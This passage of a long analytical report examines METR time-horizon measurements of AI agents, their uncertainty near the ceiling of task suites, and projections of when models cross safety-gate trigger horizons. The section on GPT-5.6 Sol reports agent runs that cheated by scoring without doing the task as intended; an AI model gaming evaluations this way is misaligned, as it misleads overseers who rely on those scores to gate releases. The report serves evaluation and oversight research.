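Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest, repeating this until they had held out every family. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from six models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual models, the data were not enough to determine which method was better. The two curves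 were almost identical for the strongest models, so using the spline would barely change the current horizon from which a forecast would start.

In Kwa and colleagues' data, the best horizon rose from about five minutes for the first GPT-4 to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Most of this almost eightfold increase lies in the flat stretch, so someone who took it as equal to a later eightfold increase, such as from 39 minutes to five hours, would overestimate how much the earlier models had improved.

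Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and they found an unexpected reason to trust METR's chart as a record of progress. They gave each model an ability score based on its results across all the tasks, then rescaled the scores to compare them with METR's horizons. The scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the spline's horizons did. METR's straight-line fit seems to have measured general ability on its tasks quite well, even where it got the number of minutes wrong.

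A trigger horizon is set in hours, however, and the trend would have to continue through task lengths that TH1.1 doesn't cover. None of its tasks takes more than 30 hours, while Kwa and colleagues' one-month mark is 167 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond the tested range. If difficulty flattens out again between a day and a month, a small improvement could carry a model through that range and past the trigger long before the projected date. If difficulty rises steeply there, the model would reach the trigger later than projected, and the developer would have its safeguards ready early.

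## Reading the measure when models outgrow the tests

Since Anthropic dropped its eight-hour threshold, METR and others have discussed trigger horizons from 20 hours to several thousand. The tasks that mostly determined METR's original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). A model that comes close to a trigger has therefore already passed most of the tests, and its horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks in the suite. This makes the measure least certain when someone would want to use it for a gate, a rule that holds up a release or a training run until safeguards are in place.

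### Why a few tasks decide the answer

Lee explains that to locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs both easy tasks that the model can solve and harder ones that it can't. Together, the results constrain the fitted curve on both sides of 50%. If the model solves nearly everything, the curve reaches 50% somewhere past the longest task, and only its formula determines where.

Suppose a suite's longest tasks are five 16-hour jobs. To keep the sums simple, ignore the shorter tasks and assume the slope of 1 from the earlier example, so that p = h/(h + t). An agent that succeeds at three of the jobs has a 60% success rate at 16 hours, which gives a horizon of 24 hours. If it succeeds at four, the horizon is 64 hours. If it succeeds at all five, the results set no upper limit and are consistent with a horizon of either 200 or 2,000 hours. Extra runs add little information, because an agent's runs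 on the same task usually all end the same way.

The estimated horizon depends as much on the slope of the fitted curve as on the number of tasks solved. If the agent that solved four of the five tasks has a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, its horizon is 256 hours instead of 64. Easy tasks provide the evidence to tell the two slopes apart. On one-hour tasks, the steeper curve predicts a success rate of 98% and the flatter one 94%, so a few stray failures on short tasks could quadruple the estimated horizon.

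METR expects errors in the human times it uses as task lengths to push up the 50% horizons of the strongest models. These errors make success appear to depend less on length than it really does, so the fitted curve is too flat. One correction would cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. Capping task lengths at eight hours had a smaller effect, of 10 to 15%.

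METR's published intervals also leave out this uncertainty because they treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for it and got intervals 14% wider. This is a blog post with mostly AI-written code, and it needs checking, but one would expect the intervals to widen.

With errors this large, a jump at the top of the chart is hard to interpret. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was measurement error. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

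### Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable dates from the same day. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are that long.

The words "at least" can mislead, because they reflect how far the suite can measure and don't guarantee a minimum. The interval goes down to 8.5 hours. The top of the interval is no more certain, since it is nearly twice the length of the longest task in the suite and comes entirely from extending the curve.

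The newsletter Faster, Please! reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the model had completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, and it repeated METR's warning about noise. Completing some tasks of a given length is much easier than reaching a horizon of that length, as the invented agent's single 16-hour success showed.

A developer could not have acted sensibly on this reading alone. For example, the developer that wants six months' notice of a 167-hour horizon, and expects horizons to double every three and a half months, must act at about 51 hours. Mythos Preview has already passed that point if its true horizon is at the top of the interval, but if it is at the bottom, the developer has about nine months left before it must act.

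The width of an interval is also an unreliable sign that a model has outgrown the tests. The interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of about 6.5, while that for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 12, although METR rated Mythos Preview the more capable of the two. The bootstrap only resamples METR's existing tasks, so the interval does not reflect how a model would have done on harder tasks METR has not yet written.

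### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR counted the runs in which the agent cheated by scoring without doing the task as intended.

When an agent takes a shortcut, counting the run as a failure gives the shortest horizon, counting it as a success gives the longest, and leaving it out gives one in between. Crediting the agent seems wrong because it did not do the job. But it might have done the job properly if the shortcut had not been there, and then a failure understates its ability. Leaving these runs out avoids that guess, but it removes results for the longest tasks in the suite, where METR has few.

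METR considers none of the three readings robust. Two are far above 16 hours, where its tasks run out. The third is under 16 hours only because of a decision about scoring, and it would make GPT-5.6 Sol slightly weaker than Opus 4.6. The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At three and a half months per doubling, that is about 16 months of progress. The one-month trigger falls between them, far above the lowest reading and well below the highest.

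A few scoring decisions can change a horizon greatly when a suite has so few long tasks. In the example with five 16-hour tasks, reclassifying one success as a failure would cut the horizon from 64 hours to 24.

A gate based on time horizons therefore needs a rule for counting these runs, written before the results come in. Otherwise a developer that wants to release GPT-5.6 Sol can cite METR's figure of 11 hours while a critic cites METR's figure of 270.

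### Longer tasks and TH2

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, and the additional long tasks in TH1.1 did narrow the intervals for strong models. But it is hard to measure how long such tasks take people. METR had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and on only five of 31 in TH1.1. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the time its testers took when they checked the task. For a one-month trigger, timing three attempts at each of 30 tasks of that length would take about 15,000 hours of skilled work, six times what METR collected for all of TH1.

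The suite must also include tasks much longer than the trigger horizon. With a slope of 1, a model whose horizon is exactly 167 hours would still succeed at one in five tasks of 668 hours, or four working months. An evaluator would want tasks of about that length to bracket a one-month horizon as securely as METR once bracketed one-hour horizons. Models may also outgrow the new suite quickly. METR released TH1.1 in January 2026 and was warning readers about its ceiling by May.

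METR built TH2, the suite of much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, to try to raise that ceiling. The results are for public models, so they don't show how far a developer's unreleased models have advanced. The post's appendices cover estimating difficulty, timing people, and diagnostics for the horizons.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian recommended reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. The plots test whether a horizon measures what it is meant to, which depends on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In TH1.1, among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI.

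In press coverage of the new chart, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. This third-hand account gives neither a confidence interval nor a success rate for the one-week figure. A regulator couldn't compare that figure with a trigger horizon, because a model's horizon at 50% success is several times its horizon at 80%.

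### Predicting a horizon from a capability index

An evaluator can also avoid long tasks and predict a model's horizon from its scores on other tests. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The critic who compared benchmark horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal records describes a rule of thumb for converting it. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had measured. As a formula:

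H = H₀ × 2^(ΔE/5)

- H is the predicted 80% horizon of the new model.
- H₀ is the 80% horizon of a model that METR has measured.
- ΔE is the number of ECI points by which the new model leads.

Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours. By this rule, a model ten points ahead would have an 80% horizon of 16 hours.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, made an estimate of this kind from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, and put the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. Naam does not say what success rate this assumes. Naam's own comparisons imply index-based 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, so Todd's figure is probably a 50% horizon. It is close to the working week that the press reported for TH2. This mildly supports the method, but the two figures come from different companies' models and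 neither is precise.

The prediction assumes, among other things, that the conversion from ECI points to horizon doublings stays the same beyond the horizons METR could measure, which is where people would use it. The record so far gives reason to doubt this. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI considers the two findings consistent with each other, but taken at face value they mean that each doubling of the horizon has taken about a third more index points since 2024 than before. If a doubling now takes five points, it used to take about 3.7, so a 15-point lead would mean three doublings at the new rate and four at the old one.

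The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code, and found none. One possible reason is that the test gives models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But if the difference is real, an index based mostly on skills that developers train for would rise faster than one based on other skills, and would predict a longer horizon for the same model.

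The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At five points per doubling, the horizon predicted from the top of that interval is 2.6 times the one predicted from the bottom. That ratio doesn't include any error in converting the score to a horizon.

Todd's version also assumes that Anthropic's index, AECI, behaves like Epoch AI's. Outsiders can't easily check that, because Anthropic calculates the scores from its own tests. Yet METR based its finding of faster progress at Anthropic on AECI. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, reports the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

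An index is still useful for deciding when to measure a model's horizon directly. A developer running ordinary benchmarks on a new model could calculate the implied horizon with almost no extra work, and begin the slower direct measurement if the result came within two or three doublings of the trigger.

### When a reading should not decide a gate

The table shows how far each model is from a 167-hour trigger at the low and high ends of its range. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range runs from METR's lowest reading to its highest. For the other models, it is the 95% interval.

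| Model | Low end | High end | Doublings left to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8 hours | 12 hours | 5.9 to 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 hours | 66 hours | 5.0 to 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 hours | 55 hours | 4.3 to 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours | 3.9 to none |

Any of these signs is a reason not to let a horizon settle whether a model has crossed a trigger:

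- The horizon, or the upper end of its interval, is longer than all but a few of the tasks. For TH1.1 this begins at about 16 hours.
- The range includes the trigger, or the point before it at which the developer has promised to act.
- Leaving out one family of tasks moves the model to the other side of the trigger. Without the RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 lost almost five of its 12 hours.
- The answer depends on how the evaluator counts cheating, or on which of several reasonable curves it fits.
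- Nobody has timed people on tasks near the length of the trigger.
- The figure is a prediction from an index or a press summary.

A reading with one of these faults can still be a reason to begin safeguards if the burden of proof is on the developer. Of the four models, only Claude Opus 4.5 has a range entirely on one side of 20 hours, the lowest mark in METR's discussion of danger.

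## Fitting the trend and projecting a crossing date

Once a developer has a horizon it is willing to rely on, it needs the trigger horizon and the doubling time to project a crossing date. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the doubling time, because published figures range from about 70 days to 207 days.

### The formula and a worked example

The crossing date is

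D = D₀ + d × log₂(H* ÷ H₀)

- D is the crossing date.
- D₀ is the release date of the leading model.
- H₀ is that model's time horizon.
- H* is the trigger horizon.
- d is the doubling time.

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The trigger of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the trend crosses the trigger 338 days later, in January 2027. At 131 days it crosses in June 2027, and at 207 days in April 2028.

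People often write the formula with today's date in place of D₀, which is correct only on the day the model comes out. Combining the 12-hour figure with the date of METR's November 2026 update would give a crossing date nine and a half months too late.

The projection can also start from a newer model. The press account of TH2 put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about a working week, or 40 hours. Reaching 167 hours takes 2.1 more doublings, so at the 3.6 months per doubling in the same account, the trend crosses in April 2027. Starting from Opus 4.6 at that pace gives March 2027. The two dates agree well, though the press account gave no success rate for the Astra figure.

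### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Suppose every measured horizon is too long by a factor k. The true horizon is then H₀ ÷ k, and the formula gives

log₂(k × H* ÷ H₀) = log₂(H* ÷ H₀) + log₂(k)

A level error of factor k therefore moves the crossing date by log₂(k) doubling times, however far away the trigger is. A factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, and a factor of ten moves it by 3.3. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they said that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would still be doing days or weeks of software work within a decade.

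The error disappears if the developer sets the trigger on the same faulty scale. With a trigger of "four doublings beyond Opus 4.6", the factor k appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The error remains with a trigger taken from outside the tests, such as the working month a new employee needs to settle in.

An error in the doubling time shifts the crossing date more when the threshold is further away. If the true doubling time is e days longer than assumed, the crossing comes e × log₂(H* ÷ H₀) days later. The table compares the two kinds of error for a developer that starts from 12 hours and assumes 131 days per doubling.

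| Trigger | Doublings away | Delay if the true horizon is 6 hours | Delay if the true doubling time is 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.7 | 131 days | 56 days |
| 167 hours | 3.8 | 131 days | 289 days |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 131 days | 561 days |

Errors in the slope and in the current reading matter equally when the trigger is about 40 hours. The usual advice to watch the slope rather than the current reading holds only for distant triggers. A developer whose models are one doubling from its trigger should focus on measuring their current task length more accurately.

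### The published doubling times

To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. With base-2 logarithms, the doubling time is one divided by the line's slope. The last column of this table shows the projection from each doubling time for the same growth in horizon, from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours.

| Doubling time | 95% interval | Models and tasks | Crossing date |
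|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 166–240 | 2019 to early 2025, TH1 (Kwa and colleagues) | April 2028 |
| 196 days | 162–223 | 2019 to 2025, TH1 (METR, January 2026) | February 2028 |
| 165 days | 129–211 | Since 2023, TH1 (METR, January 2026) | October 2027 |
| 131 days | 107–161 | Since 2023, TH1.1 (METR, January 2026) | June 2027 |
| About 4 months | Not given | Readings by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | May 2027 |
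| 3.6 months | Not given | TH2, as the press reported it in November 2026 | March 2027 |
| 109 days | Not given | Since 2024, TH1 (METR, January 2026) | March 2027 |
| 89 days | Not given | Since 2024, TH1.1 (METR, January 2026) | January 2027 |
| About 70 days | Not given | Late 2023 to 2024, SWE-bench Verified (Kwa and colleagues) | October 2026 |

The differences look larger as yearly growth. A doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year, 131 days by about 7, and 89 days by 17. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, based its estimate on the 80% horizon, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others. The 3.6-month figure comes from a third-hand account of the update by Kinniment and colleagues, so it deserves less weight than the rows with intervals.

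### Why the figures differ

The start year makes the largest difference to the estimated doubling time. On the same TH1 tasks, METR got 196 days for models since 2019, 165 for those since 2023 and 109 for those since 2024. A straight line through the whole period averages slow early growth with fast recent growth. If the change in pace was real, 196 days summarizes the past well but is a poor guide to next year.

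Kwa and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 lay well above the long-run line. They put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 0.6%. But a later start leaves fewer models to fit. METR's January estimates rest on 11 models that led the field when they came out, some of them before 2024, and METR published no intervals for the fits that start in 2024.

The choice of models matters for the same reason. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1. It left out some because nobody can run them any more, some because they needed too many scaffold changes, and some because they were far behind the leading models when released. The drop from 165 days to 131 therefore reflects different models as well as different tasks.

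The newest model strongly affects the slope of the fitted line because it sits at the end. A simplified trend through just two points illustrates this. Lee gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 takes 7.5 doublings in 1,059 days, or 141 days per doubling. The doubling time is 168 days at the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 and 106 days at the high end.

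| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doubling time | Doublings left to 167 hours | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 168 days | 5.0 | May 2028 |
| 12 hours | 141 days | 3.8 | July 2027 |
| 66 hours | 106 days | 1.3 | June 2026 |

An error in the newest model's measured horizon changes both the starting point and the slope of the projection, and both changes move the crossing date in the same direction. Fitting a line to a dozen models reduces this sensitivity, but the last point still has more influence than those in the middle. One remedy is to start the projection from the fitted line's value on the newest model's release date instead of from that model's measured horizon.

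The task mix also affected the slope, as the move to TH1.1 showed. METR explains that it added tasks without a rigid rule for selecting them.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from large open-source projects such as Django. Using results that developers had reported for their own models, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the tasks Kwa and colleagues had put together themselves.

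They suspect that errors in the time estimates make growth look faster. The SWE-bench figures are guesses at how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code, and they may underestimate easy tasks more than hard ones. For example, a weak model with a true horizon of 10 minutes and a strong one with a true horizon of an hour are 2.6 doublings apart. If the easy tasks are labeled at half their true length and the hard ones correctly, the weak model's measured horizon is 5 minutes, and the gap appears to be 3.6 doublings.

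Epoch AI questions how widely the recent pace applies. The three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers have targeted these fields, and they can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. METR's tasks are also scored automatically. A doubling time of three or four months may hold for tasks like these while AI improves more slowly at work without a clear answer.

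OpenAI has published figures from its own research that allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting each band at its geometric midpoint and applying METR's logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The March value lies below both bands, so it depends on extrapolating with the formula, but the pace is closer to METR's recent figures than to its long-run one.

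Release dates are the last source of difference, because METR dates models by their public announcements. A constant delay before release would leave the internal trend with the same slope as the public one, but a growing delay would make the internal slope steeper. Suppose the delay rises from two months to six over two years of releases. The same progress then took 20 months inside the company, so a public doubling time of 4.2 months corresponds to an internal one of 3.5 months.

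### What Kwa and colleagues varied

Kwa and colleagues forecast that AI will reach one-month tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They tested the underlying trend by varying the penalty in the curve fit, the weight given to each task, and whether the trend line counted all models equally. None of these changes affected the fit much. Scoring with partial credit didn't remove the gap between o3 and the long-run line.

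They also fitted the trend to only the models from 2023 to 2025, without the very short SWAA tasks. Growth was about 20% faster than over the full period, which they considered close enough to say the recent trend agrees with the older one.

These checks all use the same pool of tasks and assume that the line stays straight. Kwa and colleagues point out that real work may differ from their tests and that the trend may change, but their calculation covers neither possibility. The move to TH1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 34 days, which showed that the task pool could matter more than the choices they had tested. Every date in the table of doubling times falls before their range begins, even the one that uses their own 207-day doubling time. Opus 4.6 was by then well above their line.

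### Faster than exponential

Under steady exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time, but some forecasters expect each doubling to be faster than the last. The first-principles argument is that a system able to do any job a person can do, of any length, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, growth must become faster than exponential before it arrives.

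If each doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the last one, n doublings take

d × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (q = 0.9), the 3.8 doublings to one month take 432 days instead of 498, which moves the crossing from June 2027 to April 2027. The 7.4 doublings to 2,000 hours take 708 days instead of 967. The total time for all future doublings approaches 1,310 days, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in September 2029.

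thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can make dramatic differences to dates. The formula bears this out for distant events. If each doubling is 15% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the one-month date moves by 30 days, but the date of the infinite horizon moves forward by 14 months, to June 2028. A developer with a trigger of one month can mostly ignore the question. Anyone forecasting an AI that replaces researchers can't.

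The argument from an infinite horizon gives no date for the upward bend, and the data don't settle the timing either. Fits that start in later years give shorter doubling times, which could result from an upward bend or from a single increase in speed around 2024. If the bend were continuing, doubling times would have kept getting shorter in 2026. But the 2026 readings are 3.6 to 4 months, longer than the 89 days METR had measured in January. Those readings use different tasks and public models, so they are only weak evidence for a single increase. Some of the earlier growth may also have been easy, because a model needs little improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30.

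### A return to slower growth

Progress may slow because of how developers achieved the recent gains. Since 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. At first it used only a small share of the computing power that went into a model, so developers could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. Once it makes up a large share, similar increases would greatly raise the total cost.

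Reinforcement learning compute can outgrow total training compute only for a limited time. In an invented example, reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute, and developers multiply that compute by ten every six months while total compute doubles. Its share is 5% after six months and 25% after a year, and would have to be 125% after eighteen months. Once reinforcement learning uses all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

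On this view, horizons should go back to growing roughly in line with computing power, as they did before 2024. The long-run doubling time of 207 days means horizons grew 3.4-fold a year, and Anthropic put the growth of computing power at 4.2-fold a year. The match could be a coincidence, since better algorithms also contributed to longer horizons.

The timing of a slowdown matters more than its size for a near trigger. If horizons doubled every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every 207 days afterwards, the trend would rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 156 hours before slowing. The projected date for a one-month horizon would slip by only about two weeks, but the date for a 2,000-hour horizon would slip from November 2027 to February 2029.

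In a related explanation cited by rameznaam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. If so, the pace should drop when spending growth slows, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI itself.

The main evidence on the other side is METR's study of Anthropic, which found no sign of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the work. As thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles, so outsiders can't check it.

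### A break caused by AI doing AI research

Projecting a past trend forward assumes that whatever drove progress will keep working in the same way. AI that helps build its successor would break that assumption. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this loop, called recursive self-improvement, in which each model does more of the coding and experiments than the last, so the next one arrives sooner.

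Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether this had begun. METR estimated the overall speed-up since October 2025 at 1.3 to 3 times, a range around the 1.9 it had measured on Anthropic's index. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of them explained why it lasted. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but called that number very uncertain.

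METR acknowledged that some of the evidence is poor. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people had answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. METR thought the figure could equally be too low if automation spreads to more of the research.

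Readers have to take much of this on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary and potentially useful to competitors. Cotra agreed that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence." The study also covers only one company. rameznaam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and a developer's trend is steeper than the frontier's while it is catching up.

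The break is clear only with the internal models included. Without them, thezvi writes, one could read the record as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of pace before or after it. A jump is a change of level, so a jump worth one doubling brings the crossing date forward by just one doubling time. The internal models continued the faster climb, a change of slope, which brings the date forward by more the further away the trigger is. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

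If time horizons had sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would have dropped from 131 days to 69, and 3.8 doublings would take under nine months. The doubling time reported for public models is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is a much smaller speedup. Either the fastest progress is still inside the company, or a given rise in the index now corresponds to fewer doublings than it used to. Comparing Epoch AI's index with METR's horizons gives some support to the second explanation, but a regulator who sees only public models can't tell which is right.

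Even with good measurements, a change in slope takes a long time to show. A trend that doubles every 89 days gains 0.36 doublings every 100 days on one that doubles every 131 days, so it takes 278 days to get ahead by a factor of two, METR's usual margin of error for a single model. Results from several models would reveal the difference somewhat sooner. But on the faster trend, task length grows from 12 hours to one month in only 338 days, so a developer that waited to be sure would have about two months left to prepare.

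## Choosing the success rate

Every crossing date so far uses the 50% horizon, which METR relies on because a 50% success rate is the easiest to estimate. If a developer instead asked when agents will succeed at a month's work 80% or 99% of the time, the date would be months or years later. For a harm that needs only one success in ten attempts, the date would be much earlier and may already have passed.

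### The gap between 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The two grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%. If the gap stayed fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, agents would reach any given task length at 80% about 16 months after reaching it at 50%.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has varied a lot between models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A few months later, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, so the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes.

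The table lists five pairs of estimates that METR made before its March 2026 correction. The last column gives the slope β that each ratio implies for METR's logistic curve.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | TH1.1 | 3.6 minutes | 34 seconds | 6.4 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 1.01 |
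| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | 0.53 |

Some of the widening probably comes from the method, because the mistake that METR fixed in March and stray failures on very short tasks both flattened the fitted curves. A flatter curve puts the 50% and 80% points further apart. With the corrected 50% horizon of 12 hours and an unchanged 80% horizon, the ratio for Opus 4.6 falls from about 14 to about 11. METR's predictions were best when it used a single slope for all models, so much of the difference between the models' ratios may be noise.

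Later evidence doesn't show the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons growing further. Naam's figure of about four hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with METR's "at least 16 hours" at 50%, gives a ratio of four or more. The UK AI Security Institute's doubling time for the 80% horizon, about four months, is close to other mid-2026 readings. The 80% trend probably hasn't fallen permanently behind the 50% trend, but a developer that knows only a model's 50% horizon should allow two to four doublings before the 80% horizon reaches the same length.

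The press reported a time horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon could be anywhere from about three to ten hours.

### From one horizon to any other

The 50% horizon h and the slope β of METR's curve together fix the horizon at every other success rate. Solving the logistic formula for the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p gives

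t_p = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β)

At 80%, the fraction in brackets is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, then 4^(1/β) = 5, so 1/β is 1.16. Since 99 to the power of 1.16 is about 207, the 99% horizon is about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 3.5 minutes.

Small differences in the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons lead to very large differences at 99%. A fourfold gap puts the 99% horizon at 1/99 of the 50% horizon, and a sixfold gap puts it at 1/380. With the TH1 ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives about 1/2,600. That means a model that succeeds at half of five-hour tasks would have a 99% horizon of seven seconds. This estimate mostly reflects how flat the fitted curve happened to be.

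### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested a simpler rule, that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Under this rule, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

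The horizon at success rate p is then

t_p = h × ln p ÷ ln 0.5

This formula needs only one measured number, the half-life. The table compares the formula with the logistic curve. The delay is how much later agents reach a given task length at the higher success rate than at 50%, assuming task length doubles every 131 days.

| Success rate | Logistic curve, fivefold gap | Delay | Constant failure rate | Delay |
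|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/5 of the 50% horizon | 2.3 doublings, 10 months | 1/3 | 1.6 doublings, 7 months |
| 90% | 1/13 | 3.7 doublings, 16 months | 1/7 | 2.7 doublings, 12 months |
| 99% | 1/207 | 7.7 doublings, 33 months | 1/69 | 6.1 doublings, 26 months |

The two rules differ by less than one doubling at an 80% success rate. At 99%, they differ by 1.6 doublings, which is seven months at the faster pace and 11 months at the slower pace of 207 days per doubling.

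Ord found that his curve fitted METR's averages about as well as the logistic curve did, better for some models and worse for others, although he had not run a formal comparison. He also thought his curve was more likely in advance because it is simpler. It is consistent with a long task being a chain of steps in which one failed step makes the whole task fail. He took the fit as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

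Transcripts support that picture better for older models. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs and found that in 12 of 31, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though it gave up too early in half of the 32.

People don't follow the constant-rate rule. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the average may mix people of different ability. He noted that the same mixing could happen with tasks, if some are easier per minute than others.

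### Ord's retraction and the problem of mixed tasks

Other researchers then fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

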